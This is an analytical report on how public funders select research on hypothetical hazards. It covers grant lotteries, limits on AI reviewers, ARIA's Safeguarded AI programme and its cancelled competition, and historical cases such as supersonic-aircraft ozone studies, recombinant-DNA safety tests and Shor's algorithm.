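The UK's AISI reserved the right to fill part of the shortlist for its systemic safety grants by lottery. In 2022 the British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, began a trial in which assessors decide which applications for its small research grants are good enough and a draw picks the winners from among those. Early in the trial, the Academy reported that the winners had become more diverse. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only when its panels cannot decide between proposals near the cut-off.

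The winners were more diverse, but it will take years to find out whether their research is better or bolder. Small grants in history or sociology are also very different from funding for a million-pound AI project. For large awards, a funder may not want to tell a minister that it chose the winners by chance.

A lottery helps a divisive proposal only if the proposal gets into the draw. B has the same chance as A if the funder admits every proposal with an average of 3.5 or more, but a threshold of 4.0 excludes B and leaves only proposals that no reviewer strongly disliked. For research on hypothetical hazards, the entry rule therefore matters more than the draw. A funder could admit any proposal that has either a high average or one reviewer who strongly supports it, provided that no reviewer has found a fatal flaw in the method. B would qualify unless the statistician's objection were fatal.

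### AI as a reviewer

Funders have too few reviewers for the number of proposals they receive, so funders and reviewers are tempted to let AI do some of the work. The ERC's Scientific Council restricted this in March 2026. According to ERC (2026), reviewers may not use AI tools to summarise a proposal, assess its scientific merit or draft an evaluation, and they may not upload any part of a proposal to an outside AI system. They may use AI to improve the language of their reports or look up general information, as long as they share nothing from the proposal.

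The Council's two reasons are that reviewers are personally responsible for their assessments and may not delegate them, and that uploading a proposal would disclose confidential information to a third party.

The results in *TASTE* support the ban on judging merit, at least for AI safety. The best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers in 60 per cent of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance. The other models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, were not clearly better than chance, although these two were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

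Some models changed their stated preference by as much as 25 percentage points when Baig and colleagues swapped the order of the two proposals. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that answered the original question closely, although they were instructed not to. In a grant competition, this bias would favour applicants who repeat the wording of the call.

If the ten researchers share a mistaken view of future AI, a model whose choices differ from theirs may be more accurate. Fable 5 also scored higher, at 69 per cent, on pairs of proposals that addressed different questions, as most proposals in an open competition do.

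Another danger is that many reviewers would consult the same model. Averaging works because independent reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose all four reviewers of proposal B rely on one model so heavily that half of the variation in their scores comes from errors they share. The number of independent reviewers to which they are equivalent is

4 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 1.6

The funder would have four reports but less independent advice than two people working alone would give. If the model tended to rate speculative research poorly, all four reports would raise the same objection to B, and their agreement would look like a consensus.

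The case for the ERC's other restrictions is more mixed. Confidentiality is a good reason to keep proposals out of commercial chatbots, however good the models become. But the ERC could run a model on its own computers, which would leave only the objection to delegation. That objection is strong when the model judges merit but weaker when it only summarises. A bad summary could mislead a hurried reviewer, but people's own misreadings of proposals caused 17 per cent of the disagreements in *TASTE*.

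A sensible experiment would be to have a model on the funder's own computers check reviewers' finished reports for statements that contradict the proposal. If a reviewer had written that B had no way of scoring the weak supervisor, the model could point to the page that describes the reference answers. The reviewer would decide whether to change anything, and the model would give no score. This would still break the ERC's current rule, since the model would have to read the proposal. The ERC could first try it on old proposals, with the applicants' permission, and count how many mistakes the model caught and introduced.

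## Decisions by a single programme director at ARIA

At the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a programme director builds a programme around a prediction about technology and chooses the projects to test it. No formula turns reviewers' scores into a decision. The prediction behind ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme failed because AI advanced faster than the director had expected. In autumn 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million competition because AI companies seemed likely to produce much of what it wanted to buy.

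### From concept paper to portfolio

An applicant first sends a concept paper of at most three pages. Staff check its format and scope, and look for conflicts of interest and national security risks. After a review of the paper's merit, ARIA either encourages the applicant to write a full proposal or advises against it.

Experts who review the full proposal score it on each criterion and give it an overall score, which does not have to be the sum or average of the others. According to its guide, ARIA expects proposals to "spike", or be very strong on some criteria and weak on others. AISI, by contrast, required winners in the Alignment Project to pass on all five of its criteria.

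The director meets the reviewers to discuss every proposal and can question the applicants. A reviewer who finds an idea absurd can say so, but no applicant can "fail" an expert review. The director then proposes a portfolio, a set of projects chosen to work well together. Colleagues scrutinise the choice at a formal meeting, and the chief executive approves the final list.

A good portfolio may leave out a highly rated project. Suppose a director can afford two of three teams. The first two use the same approach, which has a 40 per cent chance of working, so they will succeed or fail together. The third has an unrelated approach with a 30 per cent chance. Funding the two stronger teams gives a 40 per cent chance of at least one success. Funding one of them and the third team gives

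1 − (0.6 × 0.7) = 0.58

or 58 per cent. Reviewers who each see only a few proposals cannot make that comparison.

ARIA says its experts work at arm's length from the director. But the director also judges the full proposals and sits in on the discussion, so an outside expert may hesitate to criticise the idea behind the whole programme.

### The first plan for Safeguarded AI

David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, is a software engineer who previously co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin. In his thesis of early 2024, he proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let another AI act only within agreed safety limits.

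In rough outline, AI assistants of about human ability would help engineers write a mathematical model of an electricity grid, which people would then audit. The engineers would also define what counts as harm and how much risk they will accept. A much more capable AI would design a control program and write a proof that the program meets the safety requirement. The team would keep this AI isolated because connecting it to the grid would be unsafe. A simple piece of software would check the proof. Nobody would have to trust the powerful AI, because a faulty proof would fail the check.

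In one example from the thesis, the requirement is roughly

P(the AI's control harms someone whom doing nothing would not have harmed) < 0.0001

A blackout that a storm would have caused anyway does not count against the AI, even if a better controller could have prevented it. A separate requirement would therefore have to cover how well the AI does its job.

Dalrymple divided the programme into three technical areas, each of which was to answer a common objection.

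| Technical area | Objection | What the teams would build | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can define safety in the real world mathematically | Tools for writing models and safety requirements and for checking proofs | ARIA expanded it and renamed it Tooling |
| Machine Learning | AI that provably meets such a definition could not compete economically | AI that helps write the models, searches for proofs and trains controllers | ARIA cancelled it |
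| Applications | Even if it worked, everyone would use ordinary AI instead | A working system in a field such as energy or transport | ARIA redirected it to cybersecurity |

Dalrymple's wider political aim was for the leading AI powers to agree to use superhuman AI only inside such systems until the world could defend itself against "rogue AIs". He thought such an agreement would be possible only if the work took less than 15 years and delivered more than 5 per cent of the economic value of unrestricted AI along the way.

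Early on, Dalrymple moved ARIA's first applications call from last to second in the order of work, because feedback on the thesis had persuaded him that the programme needed to understand its users sooner. Nine teams were working on applications by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One of them, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains.

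### A new organisation for £18 million

ARIA planned to spend almost a third of the programme's £59 million on a single award for the Machine Learning area. The winner had to be a UK-based non-profit. Companies and universities could set up a non-profit with its own board, but could not do the work themselves, because ARIA doubted that they would meet its standards of governance and security. If the research succeeded, it could make AI easier to misuse, so the organisation doing it was a possible source of danger.

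In April 2025, ARIA offered £1 million in total to up to five teams, which would spend three and a half months writing full proposals. The teams could discuss their ideas with Dalrymple and with Yoshua Bengio, the programme's scientific director. The main competition opened in June, and teams that had not received this money could also enter. The deadline was 1 October, and the winner would work from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027.

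Applications were to be 30 to 50 pages long, with up to 10 pages for five technical questions and up to 40 for nine questions about the organisation, such as how its board would replace members and how it would prevent a later owner from taking its inventions. ARIA also wanted evidence of "intrinsic motivation" to pursue the mission. This requirement helps to select people who will persevere, but it also favours those who already share the director's view of future AI.

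Applicants needed other funders to promise that, if the applicant won, they would contribute at least £3.6 million, equal to 20 per cent of ARIA's £18 million award. ARIA would still have paid 83 per cent of the combined £21.6 million. The requirement partly tested feasibility, since an organisation that could not raise £3.6 million with £18 million in prospect would probably struggle after 2027. It also gave a second funder a chance to question the plan. But it favoured founders who already knew wealthy donors, and in a field with few large donors, the second opinion might have come from someone who shared ARIA's beliefs.

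### Forecasting progress with and without the project

The technical questions allowed for a good deal of uncertainty. ARIA encouraged applicants to list many research directions, "knowing that you will want to drop most of them". Applicants had to explain why each direction was promising and hard, and how they would use AI to speed up their research.

Two of the questions dealt with measurement. Applicants had to propose a numerical measure for each of four objectives and find out how well existing tools scored on it. They then had to predict how their own work would change the scores over two years, allowing for general progress in AI.

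Suppose a team measures the share of safety requirements for a power grid that its system can prove. Existing tools manage 20 per cent, and the team expects to reach 80 per cent by the end of 2027. If ordinary AI models would reach 50 per cent by then without the project, the project adds 30 points, at a cost to ARIA of

£18 million ÷ 30 = £0.6 million per point

If ordinary models would reach 70 per cent, the project adds only 10 points, at £1.8 million per point. The team's work is equally good in both cases, but here it is worth a third as much to the funder.

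The same question would be hard for the example proposal's team to answer. Their method raises a weak supervisor's accuracy from 60 to 80 per cent. If the AI assistants of 2028 could raise it to 75 per cent with no special method, and the team's method still produced 80, the benefit would shrink from 20 percentage points to 5. But the team could reply that their measurements of how supervision fails as the gap in ability grows would still be useful.

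ARIA's question is therefore a good one for any project on future AI, since it separates whether a method will work from whether somebody has to fund it. The answers are hard to check, though, and applicants have an incentive to predict that other laboratories will progress slowly and their own will not.

### How ARIA stopped the competition

Dalrymple explained the cancellation in a November 2025 ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*. He said every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. Results from tests by METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI can complete, had also exceeded expectations. He was responding to a trend across four or five models rather than to one surprising release.

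With the deadline close, Dalrymple told ARIA's chief technology officer, Ant Rowstron, that he would more likely than not choose no team. A dedicated team now seemed much less valuable to him, because he expected many of the capabilities it was supposed to develop to "come online soon by default". Rowstron replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised this was possible, but quickly agreed. Ilan Gur, then the chief executive, approved the idea on a call.

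The problem here was that the future system was coming too soon, whereas reviewers usually worry that the system in a proposal will never exist. Research of this kind has to finish before other people's progress makes it unnecessary, and the winner would have had until the end of 2027. Dalrymple's first thesis raised a different worry about this part of the programme, which was whether ARIA could attract strong enough teams to the UK.

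The AI that arrived early could do some of the work of building the safeguards, but the same progress left less time to build them. Dalrymple gave this as a reason to concentrate on software, where researchers can test ideas and learn from the results faster than they can with a power station.

Two other assumptions failed. In its revised thesis, ARIA says that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers has become less likely. On its programme page, it says that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make risky, dual-use AI openly available. The applications teams were supposed to demonstrate a safer way of giving people access to powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. This idea was more attractive when companies might still have held such AI back. Even a perfect forecast of AI's abilities would not have saved the original plan, because the plan also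 depended on what governments and companies would do.

### The 2026 programme

ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools for writing and checking proofs. It later dropped a planned second round of applications in physical systems such as energy networks, but let the existing teams finish their projects. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the beginning, became its director.

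In her thesis of May 2026, Ammann starts from the existing problem that AI writes software much faster than people can check it. She wants large numbers of AI agents to produce software together with machine-checked proofs that it is secure. An earlier DARPA programme showed on a small scale that software with such proofs could withstand sustained attempts to break into real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But the proofs took so much labour that few organisations could afford them, and Ammann expects AI to change that.

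The cybersecurity call offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team building secure software, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. ARIA has since chosen eight projects for a total of £22 million. In another call, now open, ARIA plans to have teams work in eight-week cycles, with a separate team attacking what they build. It reviews applications every quarter and warns that it may fund none of them.

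The new plan depends less on distant predictions than the old one, but it could fail for the same reason. ARIA's cybersecurity call (2026) cites Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to secure critical software with AI. If companies soon produce proven software themselves, ARIA's teams may again be doing work that would have happened anyway. The short cycles should at least limit how much ARIA spends before it notices.

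Ammann acknowledges such doubts. She says it is an open question whether people will still be able to steer the leading models through 2030, and she plans to keep revising what counts as an ambitious goal.

Kathleen Fisher, who succeeded Gur as chief executive and approves the awards, led the DARPA programme on which the new plan builds. Her experience should help her spot a weak project, but it also makes her unlikely to doubt the approach itself.

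### What directors do with their freedom

The best evidence on this kind of discretion comes from ARPA-E, a US Department of Energy agency that Gur helped set up. Like ARIA, it is modelled on DARPA. Its directors, who usually serve three years, receive outside reviews of every full proposal but do not have to follow them. In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney (2024) used ARPA-E's internal records to compare the directors' choices with those that reviewers' scores alone would have produced.

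The analysis covered 1,216 ARPA-E proposals from 2009 to 2015, with an average of three reviews each. Of 165 completed projects, which had received $393 million, 55 per cent would not have been funded if ARPA-E had chosen the proposals with the highest average scores. If directors had ignored the scores completely, the figure would have been close to 69 per cent. The directors evidently paid some attention to the reviewers but often overruled them.

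Directors tended to choose proposals that at least one reviewer had rated highly, and a low score from somebody else did little to put them off. Among proposals with the same average, they also preferred those on which reviewers disagreed. The study's estimates can be applied to proposals A and B from the discussion of scoring rules. A received four 4s, while B, the example proposal, received 5, 5, 3 and 2. B's average is 0.25 points lower, but its scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 and A's have none. B's chance of selection compared with A's is therefore

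(1.5 × 13.7) − (0.25 × 25.1) = 14 percentage points higher

The exact figure is uncertain because the preference for disagreement was no longer statistically significant among proposals with three or more reviews. However, the preference for a high top score was stronger in that group, which also favours B.

Directors were more likely to fund a proposal that reviewers called "creative", even when its average score was no higher. The word "innovative" had no clear effect once Goldstein and Kearney took the scores into account.

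The projects that directors funded despite low scores did about as well as the others. Three quarters of all 165 projects produced at least one publication, patent application or sign of commercial progress, such as private investment. The chance of this was 4 percentage points higher for the low-scoring projects, with a margin of error of about 14 points. The study therefore rules out a much lower chance for these projects, but not a moderately lower or much higher one.

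The finding that directors take more chances on divisive proposals seems solid, but it is still unknown whether this leads to better technology. Goldstein and Kearney could not see what the rejected projects would have achieved, and most benefits of energy research take decades to appear. Kearney also works for an investment firm that supports some companies that have received ARPA-E funding, which is a reason for some caution.

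Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues think this funding model suits technologies at an early stage, before rapid improvement begins, in fields where the existing system overlooks good ideas. Tools for mathematical proof fitted that description fairly well in 2024, but making leading AI models more capable did not, because companies were already improving them quickly with far more money than ARIA had. The cancelled competition was arguably the part of the programme least suited to an agency like ARIA.

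### The cost of relying on one forecast

To his credit, Dalrymple publicly changed his mind about his own programme. But the decision depended on a prediction that no outsider had to approve. By his account, the people involved were himself, Ammann, Rowstron and Gur, all at ARIA.

A small difference of opinion could have reversed it. Suppose the Machine Learning project would have been worth £60 million if nobody else developed the same capabilities, and nothing if somebody did. Suppose also that the best other use of the money was worth £30 million. If *p* is the chance that the capabilities arrive anyway, ARIA should go ahead only if

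(1 − p) × 60 > 30

which means that *p* must be below 50 per cent. A director who puts it at 40 per cent should continue, and one who puts it at 60 per cent should stop. Few people can forecast AI accurately enough to tell those two figures apart. ARIA could have asked several outside forecasters for a number, or read the forecasts that it had told applicants to write.

If five teams each had one or two people working for three and a half months, ARIA paid for between 17.5 and 35 person-months of work on their proposals. Teams that entered without this support bore the cost themselves. All the teams also had to seek pledges from donors and, ideally, commitments from future staff.

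ARIA had warned applicants in April that it might fund "zero teams" if none inspired enough confidence, but not that it might decide it no longer wanted the work. Stopping early was still kinder than interviewing them for funding that Dalrymple no longer expected to award. Some of their work may also be reusable, since ARIA let them publish their plans for governing a powerful AI laboratory.

At a parliamentary hearing only weeks earlier, Allison Gardner MP had asked whether the expert committee overseeing ARIA's climate research could halt a project (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency*, hearing transcript, 2025). Gur said it could not. He did not want decisions "made by committee", because a committee would be too cautious and would narrow the range of research ARIA supports. The expert committee could, however, see all the information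 about the projects and voice its concerns publicly at any time without permission.

That arrangement would suit forecasts about AI. A few outside experts could publish their own estimates next to the director's. This would expose a weak prediction without giving anyone a veto or delaying the decision by more than a few days.

Gur also told the committee that directors review their projects every quarter, and that one director had realised within six months that two projects were not what he had expected. ARIA moved to shut both down. Programmes normally last three to five years because Gur expected parts of any thesis to be out of date by then, but the Safeguarded AI thesis lasted about 20 months.

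Outsiders have limited ways to check such decisions because ARIA is exempt from the UK's Freedom of Information Act. In July 2025, a government minister told the House of Lords that ARIA was committed to transparency, published regular information about its programmes and complied with separate rules on environmental information. A peer replied that this talk of transparency highlighted the exemption. The environmental rules would do little to help someone asking about a cancelled AI competition. Gur told MPs that the exemption did not give ARIA licence to work in secret. ARIA does publish its theses and calls, and Dalrymple's interview is franker than most funders' announcements. But ARIA conducted the interview itself, and Dalrymple gave no probability for his forecast.

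ARIA's links to the AI industry have since attracted criticism. Its chair, Matt Clifford, resigned in 2026 after critics accused him of creating a conflict of interest by taking a senior job at Anthropic (Times Higher Education, *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships*, 2026). Fisher told a House of Lords committee that she understood the concern, and that the chair must not have a conflict that impedes the agency. Clifford does not appear in Dalrymple's account of the cancellation, but an agency that stops funding research because it expects AI companies to do the work needs to be clearly independent of them.

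At the same hearing, the former science minister Paul Drayson worried that ARIA's American investment partners would take the benefits of British research abroad. Fisher answered that the partners had to set up operations in the UK and invest all the money there. A similar concern applies to the cancellation of the competition, which would have created a British organisation with its own expertise. ARIA now depends more on models from companies that are mostly American.

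### The same surprise during a five-year grant

An ordinary funder would probably have awarded the £18 million, because a panel can recommend the best proposals but seldom has the power to decide that the subject is no longer worth the money. A programme director can compare the best proposal with everything else the programme could fund.

The difference is larger after an award. Suppose a funder had given a university team £2 million over five years in February 2024 to train AI to find safety proofs. If the team spent evenly, it would have used about £670,000 by October 2025 and had £1.33 million left. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) reports that public funders typically intervene very little at that stage. The researchers could try to adapt their work to the new models, and good ones would, but the funder could not easily move the money to another team with a better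 idea.

The five-year grant is better if the forecast turns out wrong. If AI progress had stalled in 2026, the university team would still have had its staff and three years of money, while ARIA would have had to look for a team again. A long grant also protects doctoral students and junior researchers if a director changes their mind.

ARPA-E's staff manage projects actively. They can end, shrink or extend them, and they often change timetables. Goldstein and Kearney found that these changes depended more on poor performance than on good performance. Even so, the average completed project in their later study grew from the 2.2 years and $2.1 million first agreed to 2.7 years and $2.4 million. This evidence is only partly relevant to ARIA's decision. ARPA-E's staff were responding to a project's progress, whereas ARIA stopped a competition because the work might succeed elsewhere.

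A competition is also much easier to cancel than a project with employees. When ARIA changed direction, it kept its contracts for the proof tools and let the applications teams finish their work, although it had dropped the next stage they were preparing for.

A stage gate is a compromise between the two approaches. ARIA had already used one in the same programme, in a £14.2 million call for three to six teams to build the proof tools. The projects were to last 27 or 30 months, with a "go/no-go" decision after the first 12, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. If the two-year Machine Learning project had had a similar gate halfway through, and spending was even, ARIA would have spent about £9 million before deciding whether to continue. But a new organisation might struggle to hire leading researchers if it had only one year of secure funding.

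The gate would work best if ARIA and the team agreed on the test in advance. They could agree, for instance, to run ordinary AI models on the team's benchmark after a year. If those models scored within 10 points of the team's system, the team would have to propose a harder task or give up the second year's money.

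## Earlier hazards that could be tested in advance: supersonic aircraft, recombinant DNA and quantum computers

Public funders paid for research on hypothetical hazards decades before the current AI programmes began. In the early 1970s, American scientists studied how a large fleet of supersonic airliners might damage the ozone layer, although nobody built the fleet. Later in the decade, other scientists put the genes of a tumour virus into bacteria to see whether the bacteria could infect mice. Mathematicians have known since 1994 how a large enough quantum computer could break common encryption, so governments have paid for replacements even though nobody has built such a machine yet.

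Five questions help to compare these cases with AI proposals:

1. What existed when the funder granted the money?
2. Who judged the research?
3. What evidence did they have?
4. What did the work cost?
5. What did it find?

These three cases cannot show how often such research proves useful, because well-documented cases are not a random sample. Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, suggests that genetic engineering "may be the best documented technology ever to emerge from a laboratory". It was controversial from the start, and it arrived when photocopiers and new American laws on open government made records easy to obtain. Historians have far fewer records of small grants to study dangers that people soon forgot. In all three cases, researchers also had something they could test early, which may be unusual.

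### Supersonic airliners and the ozone layer

In early 1971, the US government was paying for two prototypes of a supersonic transport (SST), and the manufacturers planned to sell 500 to 800 aircraft. These would have cruised about 20 kilometres up, in the stratosphere, where the ozone layer absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Congress ended the programme that year after a debate mostly about economics, national priorities and sonic booms. According to Lambright's *NASA and the Environment* (2005), the Department of Transportation could salvage only a research effort, the Climatic Impact Assessment Program (CIAP).

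Most experts who had worried about the ozone layer were worried about water vapour from the engines. Harold Johnston, a chemist at Berkeley, thought they had overlooked nitrogen oxides. Nitric oxide (NO) takes an atom from ozone (O₃) and becomes nitrogen dioxide (NO₂), which then reacts with a free oxygen atom and turns back into nitric oxide:

NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂

NO₂ + O → NO + O₂

The nitric oxide is unchanged at the end of the reactions, so it can destroy one ozone molecule after another. A small amount of exhaust could therefore do a lot of damage.

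At a meeting in Boulder, Colorado, in March 1971, Johnston asked the government's expert panel on the SST to recommend treating nitrogen oxides as "potentially an important variable". The panel voted against it, as Johnston (1981), in *The Nitrogen Oxides Controversy*, recalls. Two scientists at the meeting had calculated that the fleet would reduce ozone by only 1.8 per cent. Johnston noticed that they had used a rate 10,000 times too high for a reaction that leads to new ozone. When he corrected it, the loss came to 49 per cent. (His own calculation relied on a newly published rate for another reaction, which later turned out to be badly wrong.)

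The panel's vote was a poor judgement, but outsiders could check the argument against laboratory measurements. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, found enough evidence of a possible problem to justify more research. By October 1972, a National Academy of Sciences panel had found Johnston's conclusions credible, according to the headline of Science News' *SST and the Ozone Layer* (1972).

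### An imaginary fleet of 500 aircraft

Nobody could measure the exhaust of a fleet that did not exist, so scientists made assumptions about its size, fuel, engines and altitude. Johnston, Prather and Watson (1991), in *The Atmospheric Effects of Stratospheric Aircraft*, give the main figures. The manufacturers' experts expected 500 aircraft to burn 77 billion kilograms of fuel a year. Engineers at General Electric expected 42 grams of nitric oxide per kilogram of fuel, but Johnston used only about a third of that, 15 grams, for his main estimate:

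77 billion kg × 0.015 = about 1.2 million tonnes of nitric oxide a year

The supersonic fleet would have emitted roughly as much nitrogen oxide as the stratosphere produces naturally, according to a 1983 estimate. This comparison needs no computer model and suggests that the fleet could have had a significant effect.

The hardest part was working out where the exhaust would go. Radioactive gases from the nuclear tests of 1961 and 1962 had spread about a thousand times further sideways than up or down. Johnston therefore assumed that the exhaust would spread evenly around the world and stay in the stratosphere for two years. He did not know how far it would spread vertically, so he repeated the calculation for six distances, from 1 to 16 kilometres above and below the aircraft. The calculated ozone loss ranged from 3 to 23 per cent, and he settled on 13 per cent, give or take 10.

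This was a sensible approach because Johnston did not know which distance was right, and the problem remained at all of them.

CIAP then had until the end of 1974 to study the question properly. Accounts usually put its cost at about $20 million. *Pollution of the stratosphere* describes how the program held four general conferences, prepared six monographs and submitted its findings to an outside committee. The outside review mattered because the department running CIAP had also been in charge of developing the SST.

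The programme's scientists measured nitrogen oxides in the stratosphere from the ground, aircraft, balloons and satellites. They confirmed the chemist Paul Crutzen's 1970 proposal that these gases play a large part in the natural balance of ozone. Concorde, the smaller Anglo-French airliner, could serve as a stand-in for the unbuilt aircraft. Its engines reportedly emitted 12 grams of nitric oxide per kilogram of fuel.

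In a mathematical model built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the fleet reduced ozone by 12 per cent globally and by 25 per cent in the worst-affected area. Time's *Pre-Mortem on the SST* (1974) reported that MIT's "experimental evidence" had justified the fears of 1971, although the evidence came from this model and not from an experiment with a fleet. CIAP recommended redesigning aircraft engines to emit a sixtieth as much nitrogen oxide.

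### How the estimates changed

The US government's Lawrence Livermore Laboratory repeatedly recalculated the effect of releasing the same amount of nitrogen oxides at an altitude of 20 kilometres, updating the chemistry in its model as researchers remeasured known reactions and discovered new ones.

| Date of the calculation | Effect on total ozone |
|---|---|
| 1972 | 33% loss |
| 1975 | 10% loss |
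| 1977 to mid-1980 | A gain |
| 1981 | About 5% loss |
| 1988 | About the same loss as at the end of CIAP |

The gain was possible because nitrogen oxides destroy ozone high in the atmosphere but help to produce it lower down, as they do in city smog. In 1974, Johnston and a co-worker estimated that the two effects balanced at about 13 kilometres, well below the SST's cruising altitude. In the late 1970s, mistaken reaction rates moved that point above 20 kilometres in the model, so the exhaust appeared to produce more ozone than it destroyed. In *Aircraft Emissions*, a review for the US aviation regulator, Oliver, Bauer and colleagues (1977) found smaller ozone losses than earlier work had. After new laboratory measurements in 1980, the model again showed a loss.

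A reviewer in 1971 could therefore have been right about Johnston's mechanism and still have had little idea of its overall effect. In 1981, Johnston thought that nobody could prove the fleet safe or unsafe. But he also thought there had been ample reason in 1971 to ask for a study, even without proof of harm. Grant panels, too, need only a good reason for a study.

Two events partly tested whether nitrogen oxides would deplete ozone in the stratosphere. In August 1972, a burst of particles from the sun created nitrogen oxides high above the Arctic, and a satellite recorded a large drop in ozone there. A model later reproduced the drop fairly well. The nuclear tests of the early 1960s also injected nitrogen oxides, lower in the stratosphere, and should have reduced ozone by about 4 per cent in 1963. But ozone varies so much naturally that a 40-year record from Arosa, Switzerland, could neither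 confirm nor rule out the effect.

Johnston expected a clear answer within another ten years. By 1990, he trusted the models for aircraft flying below 12 or above 21 kilometres, but not between 14 and 19. In one model, a small change in how air mixes raised the predicted loss from aircraft at 15 to 18 kilometres from 0.01 to 0.7 per cent. The editors of his 1991 review called CIAP's assessment inconclusive in light of later science.

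By the 1990s, American companies were interested in supersonic airliners again, and panels were still reviewing a hypothetical fleet of 500 aircraft. The National Research Council's *The Atmospheric Effects of Stratospheric Aircraft Project* (1998) reports that an earlier panel had named three main uncertainties: how the exhaust would disperse, what particles in the stratosphere would do, and how the fleet would affect the climate. In *Aviation and the Global Atmosphere*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change still expected supersonic aircraft to reduce ozone. If the engines were clean enough, the main cause of the ozone loss would be water vapour, roughly the concern that Johnston had tried to replace in 1971.

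In 1973, CIAP's researchers found that chlorine also destroys ozone in a repeating cycle. Nobody had asked for this result, but it may have been the program's most useful. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland drew on some of the same ideas in 1974 when they warned about chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators. Governments agreed to cut these gases in the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

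The chlorine finding also created a problem for NASA, because a report it had commissioned in 1973 found that the planned Space Shuttle would release chlorine. According to Lambright, the Johnson Space Center tried to suppress the report, but NASA headquarters overruled it and published the findings. When NASA later took over stratospheric research, it was again studying a hazard that its own project might cause. Independent experts were also scarce. According to testimony at a 1974 Senate hearing, perhaps no more than a hundred scientists in the world worked on the chemistry of the upper atmosphere.

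### Recombinant DNA and the mouse virus

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists have joined from different sources, often so that bacteria will copy it. By 1974, laboratories could already do this, but the hazard was hypothetical because nobody had made a dangerous organism this way or knew whether anyone could. That year, a small group of American biologists called for a worldwide pause in some of the experiments.

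In February 1975, 150 scientists met for three days at Asilomar in California and replaced a pause on some recombinant DNA experiments with strict rules. Donald Fredrickson, who became director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) later that year, writes in his memoir that the rules "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". The rules restricted experiments because they might be dangerous, but scientists had to perform those experiments to find out whether they were. NIH issued its own guidelines in July 1976.

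Some scientists worried that ordinary gut bacteria carrying the DNA of a tumour virus might live in people's intestines and infect them. At NIH, a team led by Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe designed an experiment to test this. They chose polyoma, a mouse virus that can cause tumours in rodents. It is very infectious in mice, and infected mice produce detectable antibodies, so even a mild infection would show up.

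The experiment had four main steps:

1. The researchers inserted the virus's DNA into a weakened laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, in a laboratory with the strictest level of containment.
2. They fed the live bacteria to some mice and injected them into others.
3. They tested the mice's blood for antibodies against polyoma.
4. They injected other mice with viral DNA that they had cut back out of the bacterial DNA, to make sure it could still cause an infection.

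The team reported in 1979 that none of the mice given the live bacteria had become infected. The polyoma DNA did infect mice once the researchers had cut it out, so the negative result was not simply due to damaged DNA. In related experiments, however, the team put the polyoma DNA into a virus that attacks bacteria, and injecting this virus could infect mice if it contained two copies of the polyoma DNA joined end to end.

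The polyoma experiment was good evidence against the feared route of infection, because the researchers had chosen a virus that should have revealed it easily. But it tested only one animal virus and one weakened bacterial strain, and a hardier strain might survive longer in the gut. It also provided almost no evidence about the danger from bacteria carrying a toxin gene, which could harm their host just by making the toxin, without releasing any viral DNA.

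Critics also objected to how scientists had chosen the tests. Grist cites the historian Susan Wright, who quotes the transcript of a planning meeting. One participant thought that using known disease-causing bacteria made more scientific sense but would be a political mistake. Another called the subject "molecular politics, not molecular biology". According to Wright, even the weakened bacteria gave some animals tumours, and those results never appeared in a major journal. NIH nevertheless announced in 1979 that this kind of research was "perfectly safe".

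The charge of concealment seems too strong, since members of the team published a study of tumours in hamsters in *Science* that September. The complaint about NIH's announcement is fairer. A test of one virus in one strain could not show that a whole field of research was safe, and the people who made the announcement wanted the research to continue.

NIH paid for research on recombinant DNA, did some of it and wrote the rules for it. LeRoy Walters, who sat on its advisory committee and wrote the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, sees some advantage in separating these roles. But he thinks the arrangement worked reasonably well, partly because the committee met in public and published its records.

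The main drawback was probably delay, which Walters puts at two or three years at most. Fredrickson estimated that the subject also took up at least half his working time from 1976 to 1978. Walters thinks the first guidelines may have been less of a problem than the lack of a clear procedure for revising them. AI funders could have the same trouble if they write strict conditions into a five-year grant and cannot relax or tighten them when the evidence changes.

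### A proof about quantum computers

In 1994, Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, showed that a quantum computer could quickly split large numbers into their prime factors. This threatened RSA, a widely used encryption method, because anyone who can find the two prime factors of a very large number can break it. No known method lets an ordinary computer find these factors in a reasonable time for the largest keys in common use.

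Shor's method looks for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, take successive powers of 7 and divide each by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then the same four numbers come round again. Because the pattern has a length of four, the next step is to raise 7 to half that power:

7² = 49

The numbers on either side of 49 are 48 and 50. The largest factor that 48 shares with 15 is 3, and the largest that 50 shares with 15 is 5, so 15 = 3 × 5. (Some starting numbers do not work, in which case one tries another.)

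For a 600-digit number, an ordinary computer would take far too long to find the length of the pattern. Shor proved that a quantum computer could find it in a number of steps that grows roughly with the cube of the number of digits. Doubling the length of the key would make the attack take only about eight times as long, so longer keys would not be a lasting defence.

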